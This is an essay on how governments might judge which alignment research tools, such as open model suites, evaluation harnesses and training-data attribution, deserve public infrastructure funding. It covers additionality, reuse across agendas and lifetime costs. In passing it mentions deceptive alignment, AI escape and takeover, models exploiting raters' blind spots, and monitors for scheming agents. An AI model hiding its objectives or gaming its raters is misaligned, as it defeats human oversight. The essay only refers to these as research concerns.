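# Criteria for judging which alignment research tools deserve public infrastructure funding

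## What alignment research tools are and why their funding is a separate question

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers in universities, AI companies, non-profit institutes and government bodies rely on tools made up mostly of software, data and computing power, such as models whose internals they can inspect, programs that run the same test on many models, and systems that trace a model's behaviour back to the text it learned from. The usual research grant, which supports one group while it answers one question, suits shared tools badly because their value depends on what other groups do with them, sometimes years later and for purposes the builders did not foresee. A government deciding whether to fund such a tool therefore needs different criteria from those it uses to choose research projects.

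### Alignment research and its agendas

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three uses of the word "alignment" in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want done. Under "social judiciousness", it is aligned if, in the setting where people use it, it does not create or worsen undesirable social trends. Under "takeover avoidance", it is aligned if it does not work towards outcomes that people would reject, the extreme case being an AI that escapes human control. The definition given above covers task reliability and takeover avoidance but leaves out much of social judiciousness. For example, a recommender system that polarises its audience while maximising clicks, exactly as its designers wished, is not an alignment failure under that definition.

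The difference matters to funders because work that is progress under one concept can look harmful under another. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Reducing it may limit the spread of misinformation, but someone who fears an AI takeover may object that the same work makes AI systems more competent without making them safer.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the field as a set of research directions that share a goal but not a methodology. A research agenda is one such direction, with its own problem, assumptions and methods. Three examples show how much these agendas can differ.

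Interpretability researchers study a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) to find out how it arrives at an output. *eDIF* (2025), a feasibility study for a European research service, describes the mechanistic branch as testing hypotheses by causal intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal value and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes other researchers who have given up on reverse-engineering whole models and instead apply lighter methods to concrete problems, such as detecting hidden goals.

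*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines scalable oversight as the search for ways to align AI systems that people cannot practically evaluate directly. Human ratings are a core part of how developers train language models, but raters already miss serious problems. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals from the grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, cites findings that they overlook many errors in model-written text, some of them critical. It also cites preliminary evidence that training can teach models to exploit the raters' blind spots. Proposed remedies include having one AI criticise another's work and having two AIs debate in front of a human judge.

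Agent foundations is mostly mathematics and philosophy. Its researchers try to define what an agent or a goal is precisely enough for proofs. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes many of the group's problems as "deconfusion" or as the search for definitions. Someone doing this work may not need a trained model.

Each agenda also rests on beliefs about what AI systems are like. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) lists about a dozen for steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal representations while it runs. They include the beliefs that language models might scale up to general intelligence, that deceiving people without practice is hard for a model, and that models learn a roughly human set of concepts. If one of these is false, part of the work may no longer serve its purpose.

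### A field without a paradigm

Researchers often call alignment "preparadigmatic". The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes mature sciences as working within a paradigm, a body of accepted achievements that gives researchers problems, methods and a standard for judging solutions. Researchers in a preparadigmatic field do not yet agree on these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, competing schools then put much of their effort into arguing over fundamentals, and there is little opportunity for collective progress.

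Kuhn's example, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. There were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group treated attraction and frictional charging as fundamental and put off the study of conduction. Another thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion. The experimenters read one another's work and did real experiments, but they had no agreed set of phenomena that every theory had to explain.

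Alignment resembles this in the ways that matter for funding. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a list from the British government's AI Security Institute, poses two different challenges: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Under these it sets out questions for many disciplines, ranging from theoretical to empirical. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules to settle what counts as evidence in the field and how to measure progress, questions that most researchers in a mature science seldom have to ask.

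*Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* disputes Kuhn's account, reporting that scientists have abandoned only 1% of more than 750 major discoveries and concluding that science mostly accumulates. A funder doesn't need to settle this dispute, because alignment researchers currently disagree about fundamentals whether or not sciences in general move by revolutions. The paper also finds the best evidence of continuity in methods and instruments, which gives some support for funding tools.

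### The case for spending on tools

Experts in a preparadigmatic field belong to rival schools and disagree about which theory is most promising, whereas experts in a mature field would give a funder similar answers. The funder of a preparadigmatic field therefore has little basis for choosing a single theory to support. A tool that several schools can use is easier to justify, because it could help whichever of them turns out to be right.

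Suppose there are five agendas, exactly one of which will turn out right, each with the same chance. A grant to one of them has a one in five chance of helping the right one, and a tool that four of them use has a four in five chance. The tool is the better purchase if it gives each user more than a quarter of the help that a direct grant would. The case for funding the tool therefore depends on how many agendas really use it and how much it helps each one. That case is weaker if all five agendas are wrong, because the tool is then useful only if the agenda that replaces them can use it too.

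The history of science offers some support. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 scientific fields and found that the common link was a new method or tool, rather than a specific theory, a large team or extra funding. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, examined all 533 Nobel-prize-winning discoveries from 1901 to 2022 and the ten tools scientists used most to make them. These include the electron microscope, the particle accelerator and PCR, a method for copying DNA. Each of the ten led to at least four later prize-winning discoveries. But the list includes only successful tools and leaves out those that went unused, so the figures are little evidence of what the average grant for a tool achieves.

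Most of the ten tools cost very little to invent, and the average team had 1.2 members. Ernest Lawrence built his first working accelerator in 1929 for about 25 dollars, or 467 dollars in 2025 prices. Larger sums came later, when the inventors expanded their work. Lawrence's later accelerators cost about 2,500 dollars (some 46,750 today), and Theodor Svedberg obtained the equivalent of about 123,700 dollars to continue his research after developing the centrifuge. The case for public money is therefore stronger for enlarging, sharing and maintaining tools that already work in some form than for commissioning inventions. However, some alignment tools, such as a family of large language models, are expensive from the start.

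The field's immaturity could also support a different conclusion. *What do paradigm shifts look like?*, an online essay, asks whether alignment needs a new paradigm more than steady improvement. If it does, it might be best to fund mostly long shots, and funding tools is no substitute for that. A fund for tools does little for agent foundations, where researchers work with definitions and proofs, so a government that paid only for software and models would favour the empirical agendas without having decided to.

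The main objection to the whole case is that people build their own assumptions into their tools. A program that scores a model's answers to questions is built on the assumption that alignment is visible in those answers. Researchers who worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides its real objective until it can safely act on it, reject that assumption. If hundreds of groups adopt the program because it is free and convenient, the assumption spreads without anyone having argued for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when much of a science relies on one piece of equipment and an anomaly reveals a fault in it, researchers find it hard to continue with confidence until they have dealt with the fault.

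Kuhn's account of early electrical research offers evidence for both sides. Researchers who believed that electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found it. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar then became the most effective argument for his theory, which united the field. The jar came from one school's partial view and was useful to everyone, but it also helped that school win the debate, even though Franklin's theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

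Funding tools can still be justified despite this objection, because it usually commits the funder to only some of the assumptions that funding a single theory would. But the funder needs to find out which assumptions those are and which likely users reject them.

### Private code, shared tools and infrastructure

Much of what researchers call a tool is private code that one group writes for its own experiment. The group may publish the code with a paper, but nobody commits to fixing it. A shared tool has documentation, a licence and a reasonably stable design, so outsiders can install and use it without its developers' help. It may still depend on one volunteer's spare time. Infrastructure has regular users beyond the group that built it, people whose job is to maintain it, and governance rules on who gets access, who decides on changes and what happens if the host institution withdraws.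 Public research infrastructure is a shared resource that the state at least partly funds and that many research groups use, without any of them owning it for its own project.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) defines "AI safety infrastructure" more broadly, as any system or process outside an AI system that facilitates safety research and development. That definition suits a discussion of international cooperation, but it is too broad for funding decisions because it would include a doctoral student's scripts.

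The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States shows what the narrower sense requires. It pools graphics processors, the chips that run large models, and keeps open models loaded on them so that researchers can experiment on the models' internals remotely. NDIF addresses what *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls an "activation gap" between being able to download a model's weights and being able to do research with them. *eDIF* examined whether a European counterpart could run under European institutional, funding and regulatory conditions, and whether it would support researchers' actual work.

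A tool can have many users and still lack stable support. The program llama.cpp lets people run open models on their own machines. The company behind it, ggml.ai, received early funding through the kind of investment contract start-ups use and was later acquired. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues from this case that open models cannot stay open in practice if the software that runs them depends on unstable financing and volunteer work.

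Science funders have been slow to see such problems in both medicine and AI. In Times Higher Education, members of the data team at the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, complain that the usual way of funding science neglects digital infrastructure and undervalues the people who build and maintain it. They add that funders do not ask applicants the right questions. According to the blog Nintil, some tools and datasets also need a large team of staff scientists and technicians working towards one goal, which academic laboratories do not normally provide.

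### Three kinds of tool

An open model suite is a family of models whose developers release the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Many models that companies advertise as open come with the final weights and little else. With a full suite, a researcher can find the stage at which a behavior such as flattering the user first appears, check what data the model had been trained on by then, and restart training from an earlier checkpoint with different data to see whether the behavior still develops. Comparing models of different sizes in the suite shows whether the behavior increases with size.

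An evaluation harness is software that runs tests, called benchmarks, on models in a standard way. The researcher chooses a model and a benchmark, and the harness sets the wording of the prompts, collects the answers, applies the scoring rule and keeps a log. Standardisation matters because small differences in wording or scoring can change a result, so two laboratories using their own scripts may not be measuring the same thing. One example is Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's framework. Open Philanthropy expressed particular interest in its use for new and more realistic tests of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks.

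Training-data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Let *f*(*D*) be some measure of a model's behaviour after training on the dataset *D*, such as the probability that it gives a certain answer. In the simplest form, the contribution of an example *z* is *f*(*D*) − *f*(*D* without *z*). Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document in its training data, so researchers approximate this difference. Someone who finds a model making threats could use these estimates to rank the documents most likely to have caused the behaviour, then remove them and test whether the threats stop. This requires access to the training data, which is one reason attribution depends on open model suites.

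### Five tests

Whether any of these deserves public money as infrastructure comes down to one test of public need and four of merit.

1. Public need: public money should bring about something that would not have happened without it, a property called additionality.
2. Reuse across agendas: researchers who work on different problems from different assumptions should be able to use the tool, and should actually do so.
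3. Robustness to paradigm change: the tool should keep most of its value if the field abandons the theories, or the kinds of AI system, for which its builders designed it.
4. Measurement validity: the tool's results should capture the property that its users take them to measure, which is known as construct validity.
5. Lack of capabilities spillover: the tool should do much more for alignment research than for the building of more capable AI.

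These criteria are drawn from several fields and are not an official standard. Additionality comes from the evaluation of public spending, and reuse from the study of research infrastructure and its users. The concern with paradigm change comes from the history and philosophy of science, and construct validity from psychological and educational testing. Spillover is a concern within AI safety. For example, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that general software packages for safety research could also help developers advance the frontier of AI.

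## Who already pays, and when public money adds something

To judge what its money would add, a government needs to know who already pays. As of late 2026, companies, philanthropists and several governments are spending money on AI safety research. But most of it goes to research projects or computing power, and funders set little aside for the people who maintain tools that other groups use.

### Money for research projects

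The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme whose other backers include public bodies in Canada and Australia, AI companies and charities. According to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was therefore about £450,000. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the competition, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The Institute screened them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. A proposal for shared software could do well on all five criteria without anyone asking who else would use it or who would maintain it afterwards. The three winners the Institute presents as examples are a design for a safer AI system, an economic analysis of the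 rules around AI systems, and a new training algorithm.

When the Institute announced the winners, it said a second round would open in the summer. It has since closed applications and now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants.

In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) have set up AI Forge, which will support university research on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. NSF says that a forum of companies, universities and government bodies will choose and fund the work, and that a nonprofit will administer the forum. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program offers researchers access to large-scale computing and advanced models, and its marks of success include shared tools and credible benchmarks. Some of the money may therefore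 produce tools, but the program funds a series of fast-paced research projects.

Coefficient Giving has promised the largest philanthropic grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to work on alignment. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to others, and Resolution plans to spend part of that budget on shared infrastructure it relies on. The AI Safety Fund gives less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing just over $5 million, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors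 to detect scheming by AI agents.

### Money for shared resources

NSF's main shared resource for AI research is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers access to computing, data, models and software. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, who contributed resources in kind. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for NAIRR at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with $35 million over five years. The centre will run a single portal, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and train and support users.

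NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars the centre from using the money to do research, to buy or run the hardware researchers use, or to hold competitions for new resources. The $35 million pays for an organisation that makes other people's resources usable. Alignment is only a small part of its job, because only one of NAIRR's four goals mentions interpretability, security and trust. NSF also funds tools closer to alignment research, including the National Deep Inference Fabric and, jointly with the chip company NVIDIA, the open-model project OMAI.

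On 14 October 2026, NVIDIA pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, as reported in CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Three university groups will get a share, and NVIDIA says the majority will support the wider British safety and security research community. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that the cloud companies and terms are still undecided, and that the pledge is for computing capacity, not grant money. Research groups therefore can't use it to pay engineers, and its practical value will depend on whether British researchers have the software and staff to use it.

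### Four questions about additionality

Nobody can observe what would have happened without public money, so a funder has to estimate additionality. Four questions, taken in order, make the estimate easier:

1. Would a company build the tool for its own use?
2. If so, would it share the tool on terms that outsiders can rely on?
3. If companies won't provide it, would a philanthropist pay?
4. Does the state bring something that only it can bring?

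Companies that train AI models have to test them, so they write evaluation software whether or not a government helps. They have less reason to build a tool that is mainly useful on other people's models, or one whose results could embarrass them.

Outsiders need the licence and documentation that any shared tool requires, along with the freedom to publish unfavourable results and some warning before the company drops the tool. A company is most likely to agree to these terms when wide use of the tool helps its main business. The funder can ask the company to agree, and if it commits in writing, the funder should hold off or pay only for what the company leaves out.

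Philanthropists now have large sums and can move fast. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirming the grant, while NSF took a year from publishing the call for the NAIRR operations centre to announcing the award. The grant is more than twice as large as the operations centre's budget and the Alignment Project's first round combined. This comparison uses the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the Project, which the Institute reports as £5.6 million and *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports as $7.5 million. Resolution expects much more money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from donors after Anthropic sells shares to the public. A government can therefore no longer assume that a good tool lacks a donor. If it pays for a tool that a foundation would have funded, it adds only whatever the foundation does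 with the money it saved.

The fourth question is whether public money would add scale, neutrality, permanence or access rights. Scale is a weak reason to publicly fund a medium-sized tool now that one foundation and one chip company have each promised more than $150 million.

Neutrality is a better reason for public funding, because a company that pays for the tool that tests its own models has an interest in the results. But some public programmes also take company money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contribute to the Alignment Project, where expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals as a safeguard. Governments also have their own interests. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a proposed American rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose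 which research gets federal money.

States can commit themselves for decades but often don't. GovExec (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure, but NSF will review the operations centre after 24 months, and renewal after five years depends on priorities, performance and available funds. MeriTalk reports that senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish NAIRR formally, but it has not become law. Kovac adds that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 and that lawmakers have complained of nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, even as the government promises $5 billion for AI in science. A funder should count permanence as an advantage only if it has committed the money.

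The strongest case for state funding is probably the access a government can get. It can negotiate or legislate for access to models, data and records that companies would not open to a university or a charity. The AI Security Institute, for example, says it has priority access to top models. A donor can't easily take the government's place if a tool can't work without such access.

The answers will seldom be a clear yes or no, and some simple arithmetic helps. Suppose that a tool would be useful for *L* years, and that without public money there is a probability *p* that someone else would provide an equally good one *d* years later. The expected number of additional years of use is then

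(1 − *p*) × *L* + *p* × *d*

If a tool has a useful life of six years and there is a 70% chance that someone else steps in after a one-year delay, public funding adds an expected 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 years of use. The funder should weigh the tool's cost against those 2.5 years rather than the full six.

Estimating *p* is the hard part, especially because applicants gain by understating it. Written statements from companies and foundations would help, as would a record of what happened to proposals the funder turned down. NSF says that the NAIRR pilot enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". Testing this claim of additionality would require following the teams that applied and got nothing.

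### Does a lack of commercial payoff mean neglect?

DARPA's case for AI Forge is that national security agencies need things from AI that ordinary customers don't, such as strict certification and secure connection to old equipment. Solving these problems has no immediate commercial payoff, so industry underfunds them.

At most, this shows that companies won't do the work. Others still might, since Coefficient Giving expects no commercial payoff from Resolution either. The argument is also weaker for alignment tools in general than for military certification. A company that sells AI agents will lose customers if the agents don't follow instructions, so it has a commercial reason to work on at least some alignment problems. OpenAI even funds some outside work because, it says, no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe.

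A stronger argument for public funding is that the payoff comes late and is spread over many organisations. A tool that makes every laboratory's tests comparable may be worth a lot to all of them together, but none gains enough to pay for it alone, particularly if its competitors can use it free. NSF comes close to this argument when it calls the research "precompetitive" and expects it to help both industry and federal agencies adopt AI.

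Eight leading AI companies took part in the January 2026 workshop that helped set AI Forge's research challenges. If companies like these agree that they need a tool, a funder can ask them to share the cost before paying all of it. DARPA also hopes to reduce the risks of this research until companies invest in it themselves. If that works, public money will add less each year, so a grant made for this reason should include a date for the funder to ask the four questions again.

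### Selection criteria from other sciences

Other sciences have chosen shared resources for much longer, and some of their criteria suit alignment tools.

NSF's *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-1* (2024) is a competition for projects that cost from $4 million to just under $20 million to build. NSF counts software as infrastructure, along with the people needed to support it. Applicants must show that a research community has identified the need, for example in a workshop report, and that the proposed capability goes beyond what American researchers can generally get already. Both requirements suit alignment tools, with some changes. Alignment research has rival schools, and "the community" may be just one of them, so evidence of need should come from several. The search for similar tools should also cover those that companies and foundations are about to build.

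NSF asks for life-cycle costs and a plan for operation and maintenance, but this programme does not pay for operation or maintenance and does not renew its grants. That can work for an instrument if its host or another part of NSF takes over the running costs. It suits alignment software badly, because the software needs constant changes to keep up with new models and may have no host to pay for them.

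The European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures (ESFRI) keeps a roadmap of major facilities important to Europe as a whole. In *ESFRI Work in progress*, ESFRI's chair, Martínez (2024), says every new proposal needs money committed by at least two countries or intergovernmental research organisations, political support from the lead country and at least two other backers, and an agreement signed by the institutions. The facility must also be feasible within ten years and last at least thirty. ESFRI approved six new proposals in June 2026 after evaluating them for a year and a half, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Six new project proposals selected for inclusion in the ESFRI Roadmap 2026* (2026).

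Nobody can sensibly plan thirty years ahead for a tool that works on today's language models, which may be obsolete in eighteen months. But a funder of alignment tools could ask for a second backer with committed money, since money is better evidence of need than a letter of support. It could also copy ESFRI's monitoring of finished facilities, which do not necessarily keep their special status permanently.

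The closest match is in biology, where much research depends on databases funded by short-term grants. The Global Biodata Coalition, a group of research funders, provides no money itself but selects the most important databases so that its members can coordinate support for them. Its *Global Core Biodata Resources* (2021) describes 23 indicators in five categories: scientific quality, the community served, quality of service, funding and governance, and impact. Under impact, applicants supply "counterfactual" stories about what science would have lacked without the database, which is a way of judging additionality after the fact. Applicants will choose flattering stories, but a funder can check them with the users concerned.

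Some of the coalition's rules would do harm if a funder copied them. It excludes early-stage resources that mainly serve their creators, which makes sense when deciding what to preserve but would rule out every new tool. It requires free access for everyone, which would be unwise for a test that contains dangerous material. It also excludes software that mainly processes user-supplied data, which would probably rule out an evaluation harness.

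Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which is government-funded, pays for maintenance and security work on open-source components that many other programs depend on. Keeping good alignment research software working can likewise be worth public money, even if the grant produces no new research result.

### What a tool costs over its lifetime

The cost of building a tool is a poor guide to the cost of keeping it available. The budget below is for a hypothetical online service where outside researchers run experiments on open models. It covers two years of building followed by six years of operation.

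| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 6 staff for 2 years at $250,000 a year each | $3.0 million |
| Computing | $1.5 million a year for 6 years | $9.0 million |
| Maintenance | 3 engineers for 6 years at $250,000 a year each | $4.5 million |
| User support | 2 staff for 6 years at $200,000 a year each | $2.4 million |
| Closure | Archiving, final documentation, help for users who must move | $0.6 million |
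| Total | | $19.5 million |

Running the service costs $2.65 million a year, the same order of magnitude as what NSF pays for comparable services. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF awarded $24.5 million over five years to the National Data Platform, which connects researchers to data and computing. Bruch (2026), in *New NSF Interactive Discovery Laboratory Includes Team from San Diego Supercomputer Center*, reports $9 million over three years for a shared environment that researchers will use through a web browser.

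Building makes up 15% of the total, so a funder that pays only for building leaves more than five times as much for others to fund. NSF's mid-scale programme would cover neither part, because the building costs fall below its $4 million minimum and the programme does not pay for operation. If NVIDIA or another donor supplied all the computing, $10.5 million would remain, nearly all of it for salaries. A government whose researchers already have donated computing would therefore probably add more by paying for staff than by buying more computing.

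Closing the service properly costs little but is easy to forget. If it shuts without an archive, researchers may be unable to repeat experiments they have already published.

The budgeted cost per year also depends heavily on additionality. The service costs $3.25 million a year over six years of use. If only two and a half of those years are additional, as in the earlier example, each additional year costs $7.8 million.

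### When AI writes the code

AI systems can now do much of the programming that grants once paid people to do. If code becomes almost free, governments may have little reason to pay for software.

In the same illustrative budget, suppose that writing code accounts for $1.8 million of the building costs and $2.7 million of the maintenance, and that the rest of both pays for collecting human judgements and checking the tool's results. If AI makes coding 80% cheaper, the total cost of the service falls by $3.6 million, or 18%, to $15.9 million, and computing rises from 46% of the total to 57%. For a package that researchers run on their own machines, with no computing in the budget, the same saving cuts the total by about a third, from $10.5 million to $6.9 million. A small program that consists almost entirely of code might not need a grant.

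Because AI makes software easier to write, it is also more likely that a company, or a doctoral student with a free week, would have written the program without public funding. Applicants who want money to write ordinary software should have to explain why they can't produce it with AI in a few weeks.

The other costs will be harder to bring down. AI systems use computing power to write code, and experiments on large models need it regardless of how the code was written. Resolution plans to automate part of its research, yet it still lists a critical mass of researchers and a large supply of computing power as its two ingredients. Human data stays expensive when it is used to compare a model's judgement with people's, because another model's answers can't replace people's answers. Validation remains necessary because a program can run without errors and still score the wrong thing.

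AI may also take over some of this work, such as answering users' questions or looking for faults in a test. Nobody knows how much it will take over, and an AI system that checks code may miss the same errors as the one that wrote it. A funder would do better to revise the budget every year or two than to set it for six years at today's prices.

The ease of writing code can also strengthen the case for public money. If every group can produce its own evaluation harness in a few days, fewer groups will adopt a common one, and their results will be harder to compare. They would then need an agreed version, and someone to decide on changes and correct mistakes. That means salaries for a few people over many years, which a single project grant is unlikely to cover.

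## Measuring reuse across research agendas

Additionality concerns who would pay for a tool, while the first test of merit is whether researchers from more than one agenda would use it. A large number of users is not enough, because they may all work on the same agenda.

### Why breadth matters more than volume

In the earlier example of five equally promising agendas, a tool used in 200 papers, all from one agenda, has a one in five chance of having helped the right agenda. Another hundred papers from that agenda would not change the chance, but ten from a second agenda would double it.

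Breadth of reuse matters because each further paper in an agenda usually adds less value. The first ten show whether the tool works on the agenda's problems and give other researchers examples to copy, while the hundredth tends to refine what they already know. If every paper in the right agenda had the same value, breadth would be irrelevant, because with five agendas equally likely to be right, the expected number of papers in the right one is a fifth of the total however they are distributed. How fast the value falls is a matter of judgement, so a funder should consider the total number of papers as well as their spread.

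Users in one large agenda can also find money elsewhere more easily, because they can agree on what they need and approach a donor who favours that agenda. Users spread across four agendas may each find the tool too minor to campaign for.

### Finding out who used the tool

The count has four steps:

1. Collect the papers and code whose authors used the tool.
2. Assign each one to an agenda.
3. Calculate how widely the uses spread across agendas.
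4. Ask users what they would have done without the tool.

Researchers have used a tool if they ran it, or something built with it, to produce a result they report. Citing it is not enough. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for neuromorphic engineering (computing modelled on the brain), used citations as a proxy for use and found that most of each year's citations came from large review papers. People who write reviews may not have run anything on the datasets they list. Papers by the tool's own builders also belong in a separate count because they are not evidence of outside demand.

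Papers can be checked for evidence of reuse fairly quickly. *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (Baldassarre, Ernst and colleagues, 2021) describes how teams read 170 software engineering papers and recorded six kinds of reuse, including datasets, statistical methods and software packages. A second person checked each paper. The teams found more than 1,600 instances of reuse in a field where earlier studies had found little. Agreement between readers was very good, and the median reading time fell to about 12 minutes after two or three papers. At that speed, two people could each read 260 papers in 52 hours.

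These teams started from conference programmes and noted what the authors had reused. A funder starts from a tool and has to find its users, and searching for the tool's name misses users who never mention it. The funder can also draw a random sample of papers from each agenda and record every tool used in them, then use the same sample to assess all applicants. But a sample of 50 papers will probably miss a tool that only one paper in a hundred uses, so the funder still needs to search by name.

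### Sorting the uses into agendas

The 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's call for proposals are one possible classification. In its synopsis, Open Philanthropy groups them into five rough clusters: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, model transparency, trust from first principles, and alternative approaches. It acknowledges overlap and ambiguity. If a paper fits two agendas equally well, the funder can count it as half a paper in each.

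Software can do a first pass at sorting papers by research agenda. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini model to sort AI safety papers into eight categories. People would still need to check a sample, especially papers that fall between categories.

The spread can then be expressed as an effective number of agendas. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of a tool's uses that fall in each agenda, then

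effective number = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

A tool used equally in four agendas has an effective number of 4. If nearly all its uses fall in one agenda, the number is close to 1, even if a few papers come from others.

Suppose researchers have used tool A in 200 papers, with 180 in one cluster and 10 in each of two others. The shares are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and their squares add up to 0.815, so the effective number of clusters is 1/0.815, or about 1.2. Researchers have used tool B in only 60 papers, but these are split 20, 15, 15 and 10 over four clusters, so its effective number is about 3.8.

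Suppose tool A's 180 papers all concern model transparency and are split equally among five areas in that cluster, while every other group of papers, for either tool, falls within a single area. If the funder counts areas instead of clusters, tool A becomes the broader one.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 200 | 60 |
| Effective number, five clusters | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Effective number, 21 areas | 6.0 | 3.8 |

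Both results describe the same tools, so a funder choosing between the results should ask which lines of work would fail together. Five of the transparency areas (activation monitoring, finding feature representations, applying white-box techniques, toy models and interpretability benchmarks) depend to some extent on researchers getting useful information out of a model's internals. If they can't, most of tool A's papers lose their value at once, so 1.2 is the more accurate figure. But the clusters are imperfect too, because model transparency also includes work on getting models to reason in plain language, which could succeed even if nobody learns to read their internals.

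The list also reflects one funder's priorities. Open Philanthropy gave five areas to jailbreaks, control and other adversarial problems, but only one to conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, for which it set a high bar. A government should fix its own classification before it sees the applications, and publish the results under both a coarser and a finer version of it. If two tools rank differently under the two versions, breadth is a poor reason to prefer either.

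The size of the agendas also distorts the figure. Suppose one agenda produces 60% of all alignment papers and four others produce 10% each. A tool that every agenda uses at the same rate would have an effective number of only 2.5. *The software space of science* (Wu and Murray, 2026) addresses a similar problem in mapping 520 software tools across scientific disciplines. It compares each tool's share of a discipline's software use with its share across science as a whole. A simpler method is to divide the number of uses in each agenda by the number of papers the agenda produced before calculating the shares, which gives the correct answer of 5 in this example. However, rates for very small agendas are unreliable because one enthusiastic group can make up most of the agenda.

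### Asking what users would have done otherwise

Researchers may use a tool without depending on it, since they may have had others to choose from. *Software Citation in Theory and Practice* (Katz and Chue Hong, 2018) describes two surveys that asked researchers how much they depended on software in general. Among academics at leading British universities, 67% said their research would be impossible without software, 21% said it would be harder and 10% said going without software would make no difference. Among American postdoctoral researchers, the figures were 63%, 31% and 6%.

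Answers about a single tool should be less extreme, because another tool may do the same job. The funder should ask users which alternative they would have chosen and how many weeks switching would have taken. Users who want to keep a free service have a reason to exaggerate, so it is worth paying someone to repeat one or two published experiments with the alternative.

The answers can change the measured breadth. Suppose tool B's users in two of the four agendas, with 15 and 10 papers, could have switched to another program in a few days. That leaves 35 papers on which the tool made a real difference, 20 in one agenda and 15 in the other, and the effective number of agendas falls from 3.8 to 2.0.

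### How the usual evidence misleads

Applicants will usually offer numbers that are easier to collect, such as citation counts, but citations miss most software use. In *Understanding progress in software citation* (2022), Du, Cohoon and colleagues examined 210 mentions of software in recent papers from a coronavirus collection and found that 82% had no entry in the bibliography. In *Software in the scientific literature* (2015), Howison and Bullard found formal citations for between 31% and 43% of software mentions in biology articles. Even these studies count only software that the articles named, and 35% of the articles in Howison and Bullard's sample mentioned none, as Mockus recounts in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026).

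For a measure of breadth, uneven citation is worse than low citation. If researchers in every agenda cited a tenth of the tools they used, the shares would still be right. In practice, habits differ widely. *A multi-level analysis of data quality for formal software citation* (2023) reports averages from 0.2 pieces of software per article in economics to 30.8 in bioinformatics. Developers' instructions may matter too, so a tool can look more useful because its developers asked more clearly for credit. *The role of software in science* cites one study that found formal citations for 72% of R packages and another that found them in 76% of cases for three mapping tools, possibly because those tools came with good citation instructions.

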